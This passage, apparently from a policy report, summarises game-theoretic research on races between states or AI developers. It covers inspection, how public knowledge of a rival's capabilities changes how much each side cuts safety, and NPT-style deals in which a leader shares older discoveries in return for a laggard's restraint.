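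A clean inspection report can reassure a developer only if it covers what the rival is doing now, including work on unreleased systems, and arrives before a cheater could build a useful lead. Each developer also needs to know that its rival has received a clean report about it. Otherwise, a cautious developer may still race because it fears that its rival doubts it. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspection fails without penalties.

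Inspection may also reveal how capable a rival is, and this can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues by adding luck. Two states with random capabilities trade safety for performance, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how reliably the better performer wins. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close.

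In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to 1. If enmity is 0.9, a leader with a gap of 0.9 is completely safe, while a leader with a gap of 0.18 has only a 20% chance that its technology works without disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, averaged over possible capability gaps between rivals, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is low and can be more dangerous when decisiveness is high. In their main example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state facing an equal rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by giving up a tenth of full safety. Each version of the model has only one equilibrium, so the information changes how much states cut safety but does not help them choose between a cautious and a reckless outcome.

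Emery-Xu and colleagues use two historical cases to illustrate how accurate information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have slowed the race. The launch of Sputnik sped up the space race by revealing that the Soviet programme was further along than American officials had thought. Both cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and many other things influenced both races.

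In a close race between AI developers, this is a reason for inspectors to report on precautions but keep capabilities confidential. That may be difficult, because whether precautions are adequate depends on what the system can do.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also give a laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) bases its model of this exchange on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to seek them and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. The treaty and alliances both help to explain why only nine of the roughly 40 countries capable of building nuclear weapons have done so.

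One working paper models two states doing research that brings immediate benefits, sometimes causes accidents that harm both, and may at some unknown point produce transformative AI. It considers a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

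When the leader shares knowledge in return for the laggard's cooperation, it keeps its side of the deal because the laggard stays close enough to start racing again. If the leader paid cash instead, it would eventually be too far ahead to need the laggard's cooperation and would stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal.

Whether both sides want the deal depends on the size of the gap. In one high-stakes example from Stafford and Trager, they agree only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. With a gap of three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. If ordinary AI advances are valuable enough, no gap makes both sides willing to agree. Stafford and Trager find that imperfect monitoring need not prevent a deal, since small-scale cheating would not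 let the laggard catch up and large-scale cheating would be hard to hide.

In this trade, the leader keeps working towards transformative AI and the laggard accepts coming second, so the outcome differs from mutual caution. It lowers the risk by leaving only one state doing dangerous research. A laggard that regards defeat as intolerable would refuse, and so would a leader that feared its shared discoveries would help the laggard catch up. Tighter export controls, which Amodei wants alongside coordination with China, would reduce what the United States could offer in the trade.
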